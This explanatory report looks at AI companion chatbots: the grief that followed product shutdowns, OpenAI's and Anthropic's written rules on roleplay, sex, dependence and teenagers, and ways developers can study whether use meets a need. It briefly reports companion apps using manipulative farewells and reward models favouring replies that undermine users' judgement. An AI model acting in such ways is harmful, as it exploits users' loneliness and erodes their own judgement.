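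Replika's users had no warning, while Doubao's and Qwen's had 12 days. We can't learn much by comparing them, because they used different products, lived in different countries and described their distress to different people. Not everyone who had notice used it. Li never got to say goodbye. Cheng Yu knew the date but had been too busy to think about it. On the last evening Airui asked for her beef stew. She told him to wait for her to come home, but her reply never reached him.

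Reports differ on whether Qwen, like Doubao, gave people time to view their old chats. TechNode (2026) reported that both apps would keep chats viewable for a transition period and recommended taking screenshots or exporting text. According to The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone*, only Doubao did so, until 15 October. Neither app let users take a character elsewhere. Doubao's users could move some data to Maoxiang, but not the character's memory of their conversations.

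A chat history also leaves out much of what makes a character. 爱范儿 explains that a character's behaviour depends on its written description, the underlying model, the memory system and the safety rules. Even someone who copies every word of the history can end up with a character that responds differently.

*What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a forum post about an MIT Media Lab study of five online communities, reports that distress depended less on the technical change than on how people interpreted it. Many thought of their companion as separate from the company and the model, so they could believe it still existed. Lai cites similar findings from the closure of Soulmate, another companion app. People who thought their companion could be moved tried to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who saw it as part of the app mourned its death. A way to export chats would probably help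 the first group more.

De Freitas and colleagues tested a different remedy, the option to go back. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. For some, the companion stayed the same, and for others it turned cold and rejected them. Half of each group also read that they could return to the earlier version. The table shows how much participants expected to mourn, on a 100-point scale.

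| | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

When the companion turned cold, the option reduced expected mourning by about 12 points, but people still expected to mourn much more than if the companion had stayed the same. When nothing had changed, being offered the option made them slightly sadder, perhaps because they suspected a hidden difference. Participants only imagined the loss. Most saw their companion as a friend and had no subscription, so people with an AI partner might react more strongly.

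Upgrading a model might cause grief even if the developer removes no features. In a similar experiment with 302 users, expected mourning averaged 14 when the companion stayed the same, 21 when it became better at understanding language, and 40 when it could talk to more than 8,000 other people at once and love over 600 of them.

### Did harm fall?

The companies and governments that imposed these restrictions have published little about whether harm fell. Italy's regulator wanted to keep sexual content away from minors, so the obvious test was to compare how many minors saw such content on Replika before and after the change. The researchers who studied Replika instead measured distress among its users. Their results give an idea of the harm the change did but not of its benefit. Removing the feature for everyone may have protected children whom the new age checks would have missed, but if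 the checks worked, it distressed adults without protecting any more children.

Latitude had good reason to block the forbidden stories in AI Dungeon, however much some players wanted them. But its first filter was a poor way to do it, because it punished innocent players while the model kept producing the material.

Character.AI's ban could have offered a better test because it applied only to users under 18. Researchers could have compared 17-year-olds who lost open-ended chat with 18-year-olds who kept it, asking both groups about their mood, sleep and time with friends before the ban and several months later. Suicide is too rare for a study like this to measure, but it might have detected a change in milder distress. The researchers would also have had to ask which other chatbots the younger group had started using.

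China's rules could produce some useful data. Large providers must report to regulators on how many people use a service, for how long and at what ages, how they handle users in extreme situations, and what complaints they receive. But those reports cover people who still use a service, and the rules don't require a company that closes a service to find out what happened to its former users.

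## Where do written rules draw the line?

Latitude wrote its first filter for AI Dungeon in a hurry, after players had published the stories it wanted to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rules in advance, and each company has two sets. The first describes how the model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on 21 January 2026. The second set is a usage policy, which tells people what they may do with the model and lets the company act against their accounts.

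OpenAI and Anthropic both treat their documents on model behaviour partly as goals. OpenAI admits in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the text, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025 contains its main provisions on roleplay, sex and companionship. OpenAI added principles for under-18s on 18 December and clarified its guidance on relationships with teenagers on 18 August 2026. Its notes on those two updates list no change to the rules on companionship or erotica for adults.

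### How OpenAI ranks its rules

Each provision of the Model Spec has a level of authority, which determines who can override it.

| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | No sexual content involving minors |
| System | OpenAI | No erotica or extreme gore outside suitable contexts |
| Developer | A business building on the model | No definitive medical or legal advice |
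| User | A user who asks explicitly | No flattery, and no pretending to have feelings |
| Guideline | Anyone, even by implication | A professional tone |

OpenAI put its rule on companionship at the root level, so neither users nor companies that build companion apps on its models can switch it off. The rule bars ChatGPT from entering into any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire" for meaningful human relationships.

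The rule on erotica is one level lower, at the system level. OpenAI created that level partly so that it could vary rules with a user's age, and a note beside the erotica rule mentions requests for a "grown-up mode". So in the month when Altman promised erotica for adults, OpenAI's rules suggested that it might later allow sexual content but would not allow isolating relationships. OpenAI has since shelved the adult mode, but it could still relax the rule on erotica without changing the one on relationships.

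OpenAI says it prefers to place as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, to avoid being paternalistic. When a request seems to conflict with a user's long-term goals, it tells the model to mention the conflict briefly and then respect the user's decision. If a user asks whether to leave a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through without answering for them.

### Two requests

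Suppose one adult asks the model to play a kidnapper in a crime story and stay in character all evening, and another, who is lonely, talks to it every night before bed. The companies' rules sort what might happen in these conversations roughly as follows.

| | Allowed | Allowed with care | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark roleplay, OpenAI | Threats, violence, a convincing villain | Gore and sexual themes | Sexual content involving minors, usable instructions for serious harm |
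| Dark roleplay, Anthropic | Threats, violence, a convincing villain | Realistic crime, scenes that seem to harm the user | Sexually explicit content, sexual content involving minors |
| Nightly conversation, OpenAI | Listening, kindness, friendly chat | A user's romantic feelings or wish to give up on friends | Flirting first, claiming an exclusive bond |
| Nightly conversation, Anthropic | Emotional support | Reliance on Claude for that support | Encouraging dependence that is against the user's interests |

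### The kidnapper

OpenAI tells its models to go along with roleplay without imposing an objective point of view. This doesn't break its rule against lying, because people don't expect the truth from a fictional character. Gratuitous abuse is off by default, but a user can ask for it, so a kidnapper in a roleplay may insult his captive. He still may not use slurs to demean people for their race or religion, because OpenAI bans hateful content at the root level, which users can't override.

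OpenAI's treatment of sex and gore is harder to follow. Its rule allows them in "artistic" contexts, and a crime story would seem to be one. But in one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people on a train, and the correct response is tense but not explicit. OpenAI doesn't explain why this story doesn't count as artistic, so a horror writer might not be able to tell from the rule how much gore ChatGPT will describe.

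The rule on dangerous information is much clearer. If the kidnapper is also a chemist, the story can show him cooking methamphetamine, but the model may not give the quantities and temperatures. OpenAI allows no exception for context, because a working recipe is just as useful to a criminal when it appears in a story.

OpenAI's usage policies also restrict what people do with the model. The October 2025 version forbids sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, and sexual or violent roleplay involving minors. It also forbids using the service to exploit people's vulnerabilities, a rule that matters most for businesses that build AI companions.

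Anthropic also permits dark fiction. Askell and colleagues list refusing to engage with fiction as a failing of overcautious models. Claude can take on a persona with a different name and personality, but should break character if someone uses the roleplay to get around its values or if the story seems to be harming the user. When a story depicts a crime realistically, Claude has to weigh the story's creative value against the help it might give a real criminal.

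According to a passage quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude must also never "deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even while playing another AI persona. The word "sincerely" makes the rule depend on why the user is asking. Claude can answer in character if the captive in the story asks the kidnapper whether he is human, but it has to tell the truth if the user stops playing and really wonders. The two messages could be identical, so Claude has to judge from the rest of the conversation.

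Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI about sexual content. The usage policy it put into effect on 15 September 2025 prohibited sexually explicit content, including erotic chats, even for consenting adults. A roleplay could include a frightening kidnapping, but not an explicit love scene between two adult characters. This ban helps explain why sexually explicit roleplay was so rare in the Claude conversations Anthropic studied.

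### The nightly conversation

Neither company limits how many nights someone may talk to its model. OpenAI does forbid its models to escalate emotional closeness "proactively", for instance by flirting first. In one of its examples, a user mentions feeling lonely tonight. In the good reply, the model offers to listen and asks what would help, while in the bad one it says it wishes it could hold the user and calls them special.

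That word seems to leave some room for romance that the user starts. In another example, a user confesses romantic feelings, and the model responds kindly without returning them. It says the feelings are fine if they don't make the person withdraw from the rest of life. But a user can override the default against pretending to have feelings by explicitly asking for a character who loves them, because that default is only at the user level. The root rule on human relationships would still apply. OpenAI gives no example of a long romantic roleplay with someone who also has a full social life, which is the hard case for many members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI.

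OpenAI's rules also cover how a conversation ends. When a user says goodbye, the model should say goodbye too, and asking whether there is anything else counts as a violation. This would rule out the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in five of six companion apps. The model should also avoid trying to end a conversation before the user does, so someone who wants to be asleep by midnight can't rely on ChatGPT to hint that it's late unless they have asked it to.

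Anthropic's constitution uses a different test, which is whether people would endorse their reliance on Claude on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it. Claude can support someone who relies on it emotionally, but it should also show that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people come back because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to.

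Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests can give opposite answers. A woman who has thought carefully about her life and prefers an AI companion to dating may well endorse her reliance on reflection, which is Anthropic's test. But the relationship might also reduce her desire for human ones, which is what OpenAI's root rule is about. A man who sees his friends as often as ever may regret the sleep he loses to late conversations with an AI. His regret is a problem under Anthropic's test, but OpenAI's root rule probably doesn't apply because his human relationships are intact. OpenAI could still address the problem through the guideline about long-term goals, though ChatGPT would need to know what his goals were.

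Anthropic's test resembles the idea of considered preference and is just as hard to apply, because Claude has to guess what someone would endorse on reflection. OpenAI's test has a similar problem, because a person's friendships mostly happen outside the chat. A single conversation may not show whether a user is having their first lonely night or their two-hundredth.

### A stricter line for teenagers

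The answer changes in both examples if the user is 15. Under principles OpenAI added in December 2025, its models should refuse "sexualized or violent immersive roleplay" with teenagers, which would rule out the kidnapper. When it introduced the principles, OpenAI also committed to putting teenagers' safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals" and to encouraging offline relationships.

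Teenagers can still talk to ChatGPT every night, but within narrower limits. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a separate version for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI does not want this version to talk romantically, make teenagers emotionally dependent on it, or suggest that it is conscious or feels anything. The chatbot also reminds teenagers to take breaks. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that her team had identified the cues that might lead a teenager to "develop a relationship" with a model.

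Those cues overlap with the relationship-seeking behaviour that increased attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trials. The participants were adults, but OpenAI is making a reasonable guess that the same cues affect teenagers at least as much.

The new version still allows some warmth. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* reports that teenagers can choose a "friendly" style and turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Its researchers could do this from a teenager's account even with parental controls active. OpenAI describes the customisation options as a way to make the product feel personal "without blurring the line between a useful tool and a human relationship". The options could work that way if teenagers become attached mainly because a chatbot feigns feelings. But if warmth in general causes attachment, turning it up would increase the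 attachment OpenAI wants to limit.

OpenAI could run tests to settle whether ChatGPT avoids becoming a teenager's closest confidant. It has begun publishing tests of how its models behave with under-18s, and the areas it lists include self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content, but not emotional dependence. Outsiders can therefore check more easily whether ChatGPT refuses to write a sex scene for a teenager than whether it avoids becoming their closest confidant.

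Age rules are also easier to write than to apply. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, people get the teenage version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. A teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult gets the adult rules. In tests reported before OpenAI shelved its adult mode, about 12% of minors were misclassified this way. An adult mistaken for a teenager may find that their AI companion of two years no longer says "I love you".

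### Cruelty to the model

Most of these rules protect users or other people, but in October 2026 Anthropic announced one that protects the model. It bans "sustained and needless" abuse or cruelty towards Claude from 12 November. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (2026) reported that the ban applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, research and dark creative themes. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, gives the same date for Anthropic's current usage policy. That policy also applies to people who use Claude through other companies' products, including companion apps.

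The exemption for creative themes requires Anthropic to judge why someone is writing as well as what they write. In the kidnapping story, the user might swap roles and spend an hour threatening a captive played by Claude. Someone who enjoys tormenting the model could send many of the same sentences. Anthropic might tell the two apart by whether there is a plot, whether the user ever steps outside the story, and whether the abuse is aimed at the character or at Claude. None of these signs is reliable, and AI Dungeon's first filter banned innocent players even though it had an easier distinction to make. Limiting the ban to extreme cases should reduce such mistakes.

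Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether what happens to them matters for their own sake. The ban is a precaution in case they do. Most users lose nothing by it, since few have a good reason to be cruel to a chatbot for hours.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because a model that learns in training that its welfare matters could become very hard to control. His objection is mainly to what developers teach models. A company could forbid users to abuse a chatbot without telling the chatbot that it can suffer, although a published rule may well end up in later models' training data.

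### What companies think their product is for

Suleyman had already drawn his line on companionship in an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, which argued that developers should not build AI that seems conscious. He feared that people would believe it had feelings and campaign for its rights, as some of the users Lopez described were already doing. In October, shortly after Altman promised erotica, Suleyman said that Microsoft would not offer it.

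xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has gone the other way. In July 2025 it added animated companions to its Grok app, including Ani, a flirtatious character in the style of Japanese animation. Someone who flirts with Ani is using the product as xAI intended, so this isn't repurposing.

OpenAI's position on AI consciousness is somewhere between Anthropic's and Microsoft's. When an adult asks ChatGPT whether it is conscious, OpenAI wants it to treat the question as open, and counts a flat "no" or a flat "yes" as a violation. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman would prefer the "no". For teenagers, OpenAI has moved closer to his view and doesn't allow ChatGPT to imply that it is conscious. The model is the same whatever the user's age, so this rule must rest on how OpenAI thinks the answer affects the user.

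### Law, evidence and judgement

American law settles fewer of these questions than the companies' documents do. California's SB 243, as it took effect on 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it may include a general-purpose assistant not marketed as a companion.

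California's law requires operators to make clear that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The law does not forbid adults from having AI partners or writing erotica with them. It also does not forbid a chatbot from telling a teenager that it has feelings, so OpenAI's rule on that goes further than California requires. China's rules ban virtual partners for minors outright, which leaves companies much less to decide.

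The evidence of harm is stronger for some rules than for others. A recipe for a chemical weapon is clearly dangerous, even without a trial. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment on manipulative farewells directly supports the rule on goodbyes. The bans on feigned feelings and escalating closeness have only partial support, because Kirk and colleagues found that warm models increased attachment but did not find that they worsened emotional health. OpenAI's root rule on human relationships goes beyond what researchers have shown, since isolation could be a cause of heavy use as well as a result.

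Rules on sex between fictional adults depend mostly on what each company wants its product to be. California doesn't require them, and OpenAI wants more research on explicit chats. Anthropic forbids erotic chats, OpenAI is open to allowing them, and xAI sells flirtation to subscribers, although all three could read the same studies. A company is entitled not to sell erotica, just as a bookshop is. But users who encounter such a rule may think the company considers their request harmful.

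The reason for a rule also affects what should change it. OpenAI should revise a rule based on harm when better evidence arrives, and a rule based on law when the law changes. A rule about what the product is for can change with the company's strategy, as the rule on erotica did twice in six months. The commentary in the Model Spec already explains the reasons for some provisions. If OpenAI and Anthropic gave the basis for each of their rules on companionship and sex, users could tell which rules might change before building a persona that depends on them.

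## How can a developer tell a need from a harmful use?

Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on companionship go further than the research behind them. A developer who wants better evidence has plenty of data, but much of it would look the same whether a practice met a need or did harm. An observation helps to distinguish between interpretations only if it is more likely under one than another.

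### How much one observation can show

Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a new practice meets a need and that the product's own pull sustains it. Then use of the practice grows. In this invented example, growth has a probability of 0.9 if there is a need and 0.8 if there is only a pull. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

P(need, given growth) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

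The developer has learned almost nothing. Now suppose users give up the practice for a month, and most then say they are glad to have it in their lives. If this result has a probability of 0.7 under need and 0.2 under pull, the probability of need rises from 0.5 to 0.78. The table adds two more cases, which also use invented numbers and start from even odds.

| Observation | Probability if need | Probability if pull | Probability of need afterwards |
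|---|---|---|---|
| Use grows | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Users are upset in their first week without it | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.53 |
| Most users endorse it after a month's break | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.78 |
| Most users don't endorse it after a month's break | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.27 |

The ratio of the two probabilities determines how much the developer should change their estimate. The ratio is 3.5 for endorsement and 1.125 for growth, so it would take about eleven independent observations of growth to match one endorsement. Eleven months of growth wouldn't count as eleven independent observations, because whatever caused the first month's growth probably caused the rest.

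The answer is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. If a product can also persuade people to endorse it, endorsement might have a probability of 0.5 under pull, and the probability of need would rise only to 0.58. Developers should write down their estimates before they see the results, when it is harder to pick numbers that suit them. They should also estimate separately for different groups of users, since a practice can meet a need for some people and trap others.

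### Getting more out of usage data

Developers can learn more from behaviour when they can tie it to an action with a clear meaning. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried this with Twitter notifications in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no property of each notification and assumed that nobody clicks "See less often" on one they value. They call that click the anchor.

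An invented example shows how an anchor works. Suppose half of all notifications are worthless to the people who get them, and people click "See less often" on 2% of all notifications, but only on worthless ones. The click rate among worthless notifications is then 4%. If the click rate among notifications that people reply to is only 0.4%, about a tenth of those are worthless (0.4 ÷ 4), so a notification that gets a reply has a 90% chance of being valuable to the person who replied. This works if a worthless notification is equally likely to get the click whether or not the person replied.

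That condition failed for people who opened a notification, because they often did so to find out whether they disliked it. Before Milli and colleagues allowed for this, their model estimated a 0.32 probability that a user valued a notification they had opened, below its starting value of 0.5. Afterwards the estimate was 0.65, compared with 0.84 for following a link and 0.93 for replying. A long stay in the app was stronger evidence of value if the user had come in by opening the notification on their phone's home screen (0.91) than if they were already in the app (0.64).

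A chatbot developer could use a request to delete a persona as an anchor. But people who feel unable to stop may never make that request, and the method would count their nightly sessions as valuable. Milli and colleagues recommend checking such a measure against surveys, users' reasons for their behavior, and what happens when a platform relies on it. They tested only whether the model's results were coherent, and they reported no change to Twitter's notifications.

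Kleinberg and colleagues, whose model of a reflective and an impulsive self explains how long sessions can mislead, suggest adding a small survey to the usage data. Take two invented products whose sessions both average six items. Each item is worth 3.2 while the user still benefits, and the time it takes is worth 1. In the first product, people mostly continue because they still benefit (q = 0.8, p = 0.5). In the second, they mostly continue on impulse (q = 0.5, p = 0.8). The formula of Kleinberg and colleagues gives the average net benefit of sessions of different lengths:

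| Items in the session | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 17.0 | −1.8 |

A developer can't tell these products apart by average session length, but could do so with a survey after each session. Satisfaction keeps rising with session length for the first product but soon starts to fall for the second. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that, in long enough sessions, satisfaction rises with length when q is greater than p and falls when p is greater than q. A developer could use a modest number of survey answers to decide how far to trust millions of session records.

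Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest asking people how long they want to spend on a product and comparing that with how long they do spend. The gap measures how much the product draws people into using it more than they want. Developers shouldn't simply try to minimise the gap, since it could also shrink because people have stopped using the product. The paper is theoretical, and they did not try these methods on a real platform.

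### Asking later

A survey at the end of a conversation can have the same fault as a thumbs-up. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model was undermining people's own judgement. The Decoder reported that the people affected rated these conversations positively at first, and that the reward models used in training sometimes scored replies that could undermine someone's judgement higher than replies that couldn't. An immediate rating is therefore likely to be good whether the use meets a need or does harm. Asking a month later can show whether the relief lasted.

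Anthropic has begun to do this. Its *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026) reports a survey of 2,192 Claude users in March, 624 of whom were surveyed again in September. How people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. According to 虎嗅网, people who used AI more deliberately scored higher on all four measures of wellbeing, and the correlation was strongest for self-knowledge, at 0.36. 虎嗅网 also reports that more than a third of respondents sometimes used AI out of habit rather than need, and that people's average rating of their own capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 over the six months. Their relationships did not change significantly, though 7% had turned to AI instead of asking someone for help.

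These results support the case against judging a practice by hours of use. They don't show that deliberate use makes people happier, because someone whose life is going well may also feel more in control of their habits. The study also covered Claude users in general, most of whom don't use it for companionship.

Later answers can also be unreliable. People have a reason to say a persona was worth it if they spent a year on it, or that it wasn't if their friends mocked it. They may also endorse a practice because it has changed what they value.

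### Randomised trials and breaks

A randomised trial can show whether the product causes a change in demand or wellbeing, which no survey of existing users can do. The best example so far is Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial of warm and cold models, but most of their participants had not been using AI for companionship. To learn about people who already do, a developer would have to change the product they already use.

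Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who agreed to stop using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. That result would be surprising if social media met an important need for most of those people. A month's break from a chatbot could provide similar evidence.

Such a trial can mislead in several ways. The people who depend most on a chatbot may refuse to take part, so the volunteers will look less dependent than users in general. Some will quietly switch to another chatbot, so the break will seem to have less effect. A month may also be too short for someone to rebuild friendships. Researchers can learn little from early distress, as the second row of the first table shows, so they need to measure how people feel at the end of the month as well as in the first week.

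### Opt-ins and exits

A developer can also make a feature opt-in, such as a persona that remembers earlier conversations. People are more likely to be thinking carefully when they turn it on in advance than when they are in the middle of a chat at midnight. Uptake alone is weak evidence, because people would turn on both things they need and things that tempt them. Tracking when they stop using the feature is more useful.

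Kleinberg and colleagues explain how break reminders could help a developer tell the difference. Someone who still benefits from a session will carry on after a reminder, whereas someone who is continuing on impulse has a chance to stop. The product probably has a strong pull if many people leave straight after a reminder, or if more users turn reminders on as the developer trains it for engagement. Long sessions with a falling number of users are another warning sign, since they suggest that people avoid starting because they struggle to stop.

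Twitter users could reject a single notification or opt out of notifications altogether. In Milli and colleagues' model, opting out reduced the estimated probability of value to zero. Deleting an AI companion is harder to interpret. A person might delete one because it upset them or because they had made friends and no longer needed it. Asking one optional question when someone deletes a companion would help developers tell failures from successes.

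### Separating the parts of a practice

People who use a chatbot for company get several things at once, and the developer may want to keep some and drop others. After Altman promised erotica, Amanda Askell of Anthropic objected that people often confuse AI erotica with AI romantic relationships. In a post quoted by 404 Media, she said relationships worried her more because they could make users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company in many ways". OpenAI would learn little about either use by testing the other.

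To separate warmth from flattery, a developer could randomly assign people to one of four models: warm and honest, warm and flattering, cool and honest, or cool and flattering. If, a month later, people endorse the warm, honest model as often as the warm, flattering one, they don't need the flattery. To distinguish enjoyment of fiction from dependence on a character, the developer could offer roleplayers a new story with a new character. People who enjoy interactive fiction will probably accept at least sometimes. A roleplayer who wants only the character they have known for a year is more likely to be attached to it, although that doesn't prove the attachment is harmful.

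OpenAI did something like this when it reduced the teasers at the end of ChatGPT's replies and left the rest of its style unchanged. It did not publish a comparison of how users fared. The approach fails when users value a combination of features more than the separate features.

### Reaching people who left or never posted

Wu's thousands of protest posts couldn't include anyone who switched to GPT-5 and was content. Leaving out former users and silent ones can greatly distort an estimate. Suppose 80% of the 624 people in Anthropic's second survey, or 499 people, had endorsed some practice (an invented figure). If none of the other 1,568 people in the original group endorsed it, the true rate for the whole group would be 23%. If all of them did, it would be 94%. The true rate is probably well inside that range, but the developer can't tell where without contacting some of the missing people.

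Surveys of the general public reach people who never used the product. Anthropic ran one in the United States that included people who don't use AI. These surveys can find lonely people who tried a chatbot once and disliked it, or who would rather have a bus to the community centre. But they include few people with an uncommon practice. If one adult in 200 has an AI partner, a survey of 2,000 people will include about ten.

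### Interviews and public input

Usage logs don't show why people use a model the way they do or what happens after they close the app, so Anthropic built an interviewing tool, run by Claude, to ask them. Anthropic first tried it on 1,250 professionals, then invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part during one week in December 2025. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews with 80,508 users in 159 countries.

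People mentioned emotional support as a benefit in 16% of interviews and emotional dependence as a harm in 12%. Since 22% of people raised at least one of these, about 6% raised both (16 + 12 − 22). If the two were unrelated, we would expect about 2% to raise both. Anthropic found no other benefit and harm so closely linked. Most people who mentioned support had experienced it, but fewer than half of those who mentioned dependence had seen it themselves.

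This overlap doesn't show whether people need the support or are just drawn to it, because users who valued support might worry about dependence in either case. The individual stories are more useful for deciding what to ask next. A man in Argentina talked to AI at three in the morning, while his wife slept, until his medication took effect. A South Korean user talked to Claude during a difficult period with a friend and lost the friend: "I should have talked with that friend, not you." Both used AI for emotional support, but only the South Korean user had someone else to turn to at the time. A good follow-up survey would ask who else was available.

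The interviewees were active users, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears, so the results probably lean positive. Even so, 11.7% worried that AI was too restricted, almost the same share as the 11.2% who worried about wellbeing and dependency. The interviews led to the study of wellbeing that Anthropic published in December. Anthropic says it turns such research into changes in Claude's behaviour, but in the report on the interviews it announced further research rather than a specific change to how Claude handles companionship.

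For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explain their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time and differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's views, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences.

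According to LLMBase, OpenAI adopted a clarification on political content after the exercise, but not proposals to allow tailored political content or erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI acknowledged that participants had judged each behaviour in isolation, so they could favour erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance. Two months later, Altman promised to allow erotica. Public input can show what people find acceptable, but it can't account for risks that participants weren't asked to consider.

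OpenAI then tried to find out why people preferred one answer to another. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents about 15,000 criteria that people wrote or rated for 986 prompts, such as whether an answer should stay neutral. In a later test, people preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time, which is better than chance but leaves much of any one person's preference unexplained. The team released the data for others to use and did not present it as a change to the Model Spec.

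### One practice from start to finish

Suppose many adults talk to a general-purpose model about their feelings at least four nights a week, and the number is growing. The developer should first check the count with a survey as well as a classifier, because labels for emotional use are unreliable. It should then ask a sample of these people what they get from the conversations and who else they could talk to. Their answers would show which outcomes to measure, such as sleep, loneliness, time with friends and whether people go to therapy.

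Next, the developer would run a trial that randomly assigns volunteers to keep the usual model, to use an equally warm model that disagrees when it should and claims no feelings, or to take a month's break. The developer should leave out people at risk of suicide, since removing their support could be dangerous, and give every participant another way to get help. Researchers would question all three groups, including anyone who had dropped out, after one week, one month and six months.

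| Main result | Response it favours |
|---|---|
| After a month's break, people are lonelier, see friends no more than before and still want the conversations back | Serve the practice, for example with better memory and notice before changes |
| The honest model helps as much as the usual one, with less regretted time or more contact with friends | Reshape it by making the honest model the default |
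| People leave soon after break reminders but endorse shorter sessions | Reshape it with limits that users set themselves |
| After the break, people sleep better and see more of their friends, few want the conversations back, and the honest model does no better | Restrict it, for example by declining to act as a nightly confidant |
| Most people benefit, but those with a recognisable condition get much worse | Serve most people and restrict the practice for that group |

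If the developer starts from even odds and uses the invented probabilities above, growth raises the probability of need to 0.53, and endorsement after the break raises it to 0.80. Suppose people also endorse the honest model, which has a probability of 0.8 under need and 0.4 under pull. The probability of need then rises to 0.89. Multiplying the evidence assumes that each result adds new information. If the same loyal users would endorse anything with their companion's name on it, the second endorsement adds little, and the developer should stay closer to 0.80.

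A high probability of need doesn't settle what the developer should do, because the two possible mistakes cause different harms. Wrongly restricting the practice would deprive some lonely people of a comfort, while wrongly supporting it may let others drift further from their friends and lead a few to serious harm that a trial of this size would miss. The developer would therefore have to keep monitoring for rare crises whatever the trial found.

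### Objections to these tests

Many of these tests require the developer to know more about people's private lives. Following someone for six months means linking their answers over time, and the most revealing studies would also link those answers to what the person said to the model. Anthropic's terms for interviews since March 2026 allow it to combine a person's answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use, analyse their answers across several studies, and share the interview data with selected researchers or journalists. Anthropic says its terms for the December 2025 interviews let safety staff review sessions flagged for breaking the usage policy, so someone who had used Claude for explicit roleplay, which that policy forbids, had a good reason not to mention it.

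Developers can reduce the problem by asking for consent to each link, keeping researchers from reading the conversations, and letting people withdraw. But the people with the most to hide will still be the least likely to take part. Some questions about intimate uses may have to go unanswered, or be studied by a university that never tells the company who said what.

The company also has a financial interest in the answer. When Altman announced erotica for adults, *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) quoted an expert who expected it to bring OpenAI "quick money". In Anthropic's public survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Publishing the predicted results and the planned response before a trial would make it harder for a company to reinterpret an unwelcome finding.

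Outside researchers would help more. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that a few labs hold most of the data on real use and often publish answers to their own questions. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of Claude use and analyse the results independently, while its own staff ran the data collection. One group, the AI evaluator METR, proposed a study that resembled Anthropic's own research on coding. A similar arrangement for companionship would be more valuable because the company's interest is stronger there, but the company would still have to agree to open the data.

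Averaging can also override the people who care most. Suppose nine people rate "remind the user to see friends" at +6 on a scale from −10 to +10, and a housebound person who finds such reminders painful rates it −10. The average is +4.4, so a developer who follows it would include the reminder. Hitzig and colleagues published the full set of criteria, including those that conflict, and a short list of up to four compatible ones for each prompt. They warn that the short list often reflects the dominant views among participants. Developers should look at how opinions are spread, study small groups separately, and make a setting optional when one person's choice doesn't harm others.

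Some uses harm people other than the user. One CoVal prompt was written as if by a manager who thought women too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. He might well endorse the model's help after a month's reflection, so the test that separates need from pull would wrongly classify his use as a need. Companionship rarely involves anything like that, but it can affect people who never agreed to it. A graduate student told Anthropic's interviewer about confiding in Claude things they couldn't tell their partner, and said it felt like "an emotional affair". The partner's view would not appear in any usage log or user survey. Researchers would have to interview partners, friends and family with the user's permission, and the users with the most to hide from them are the most likely to refuse.
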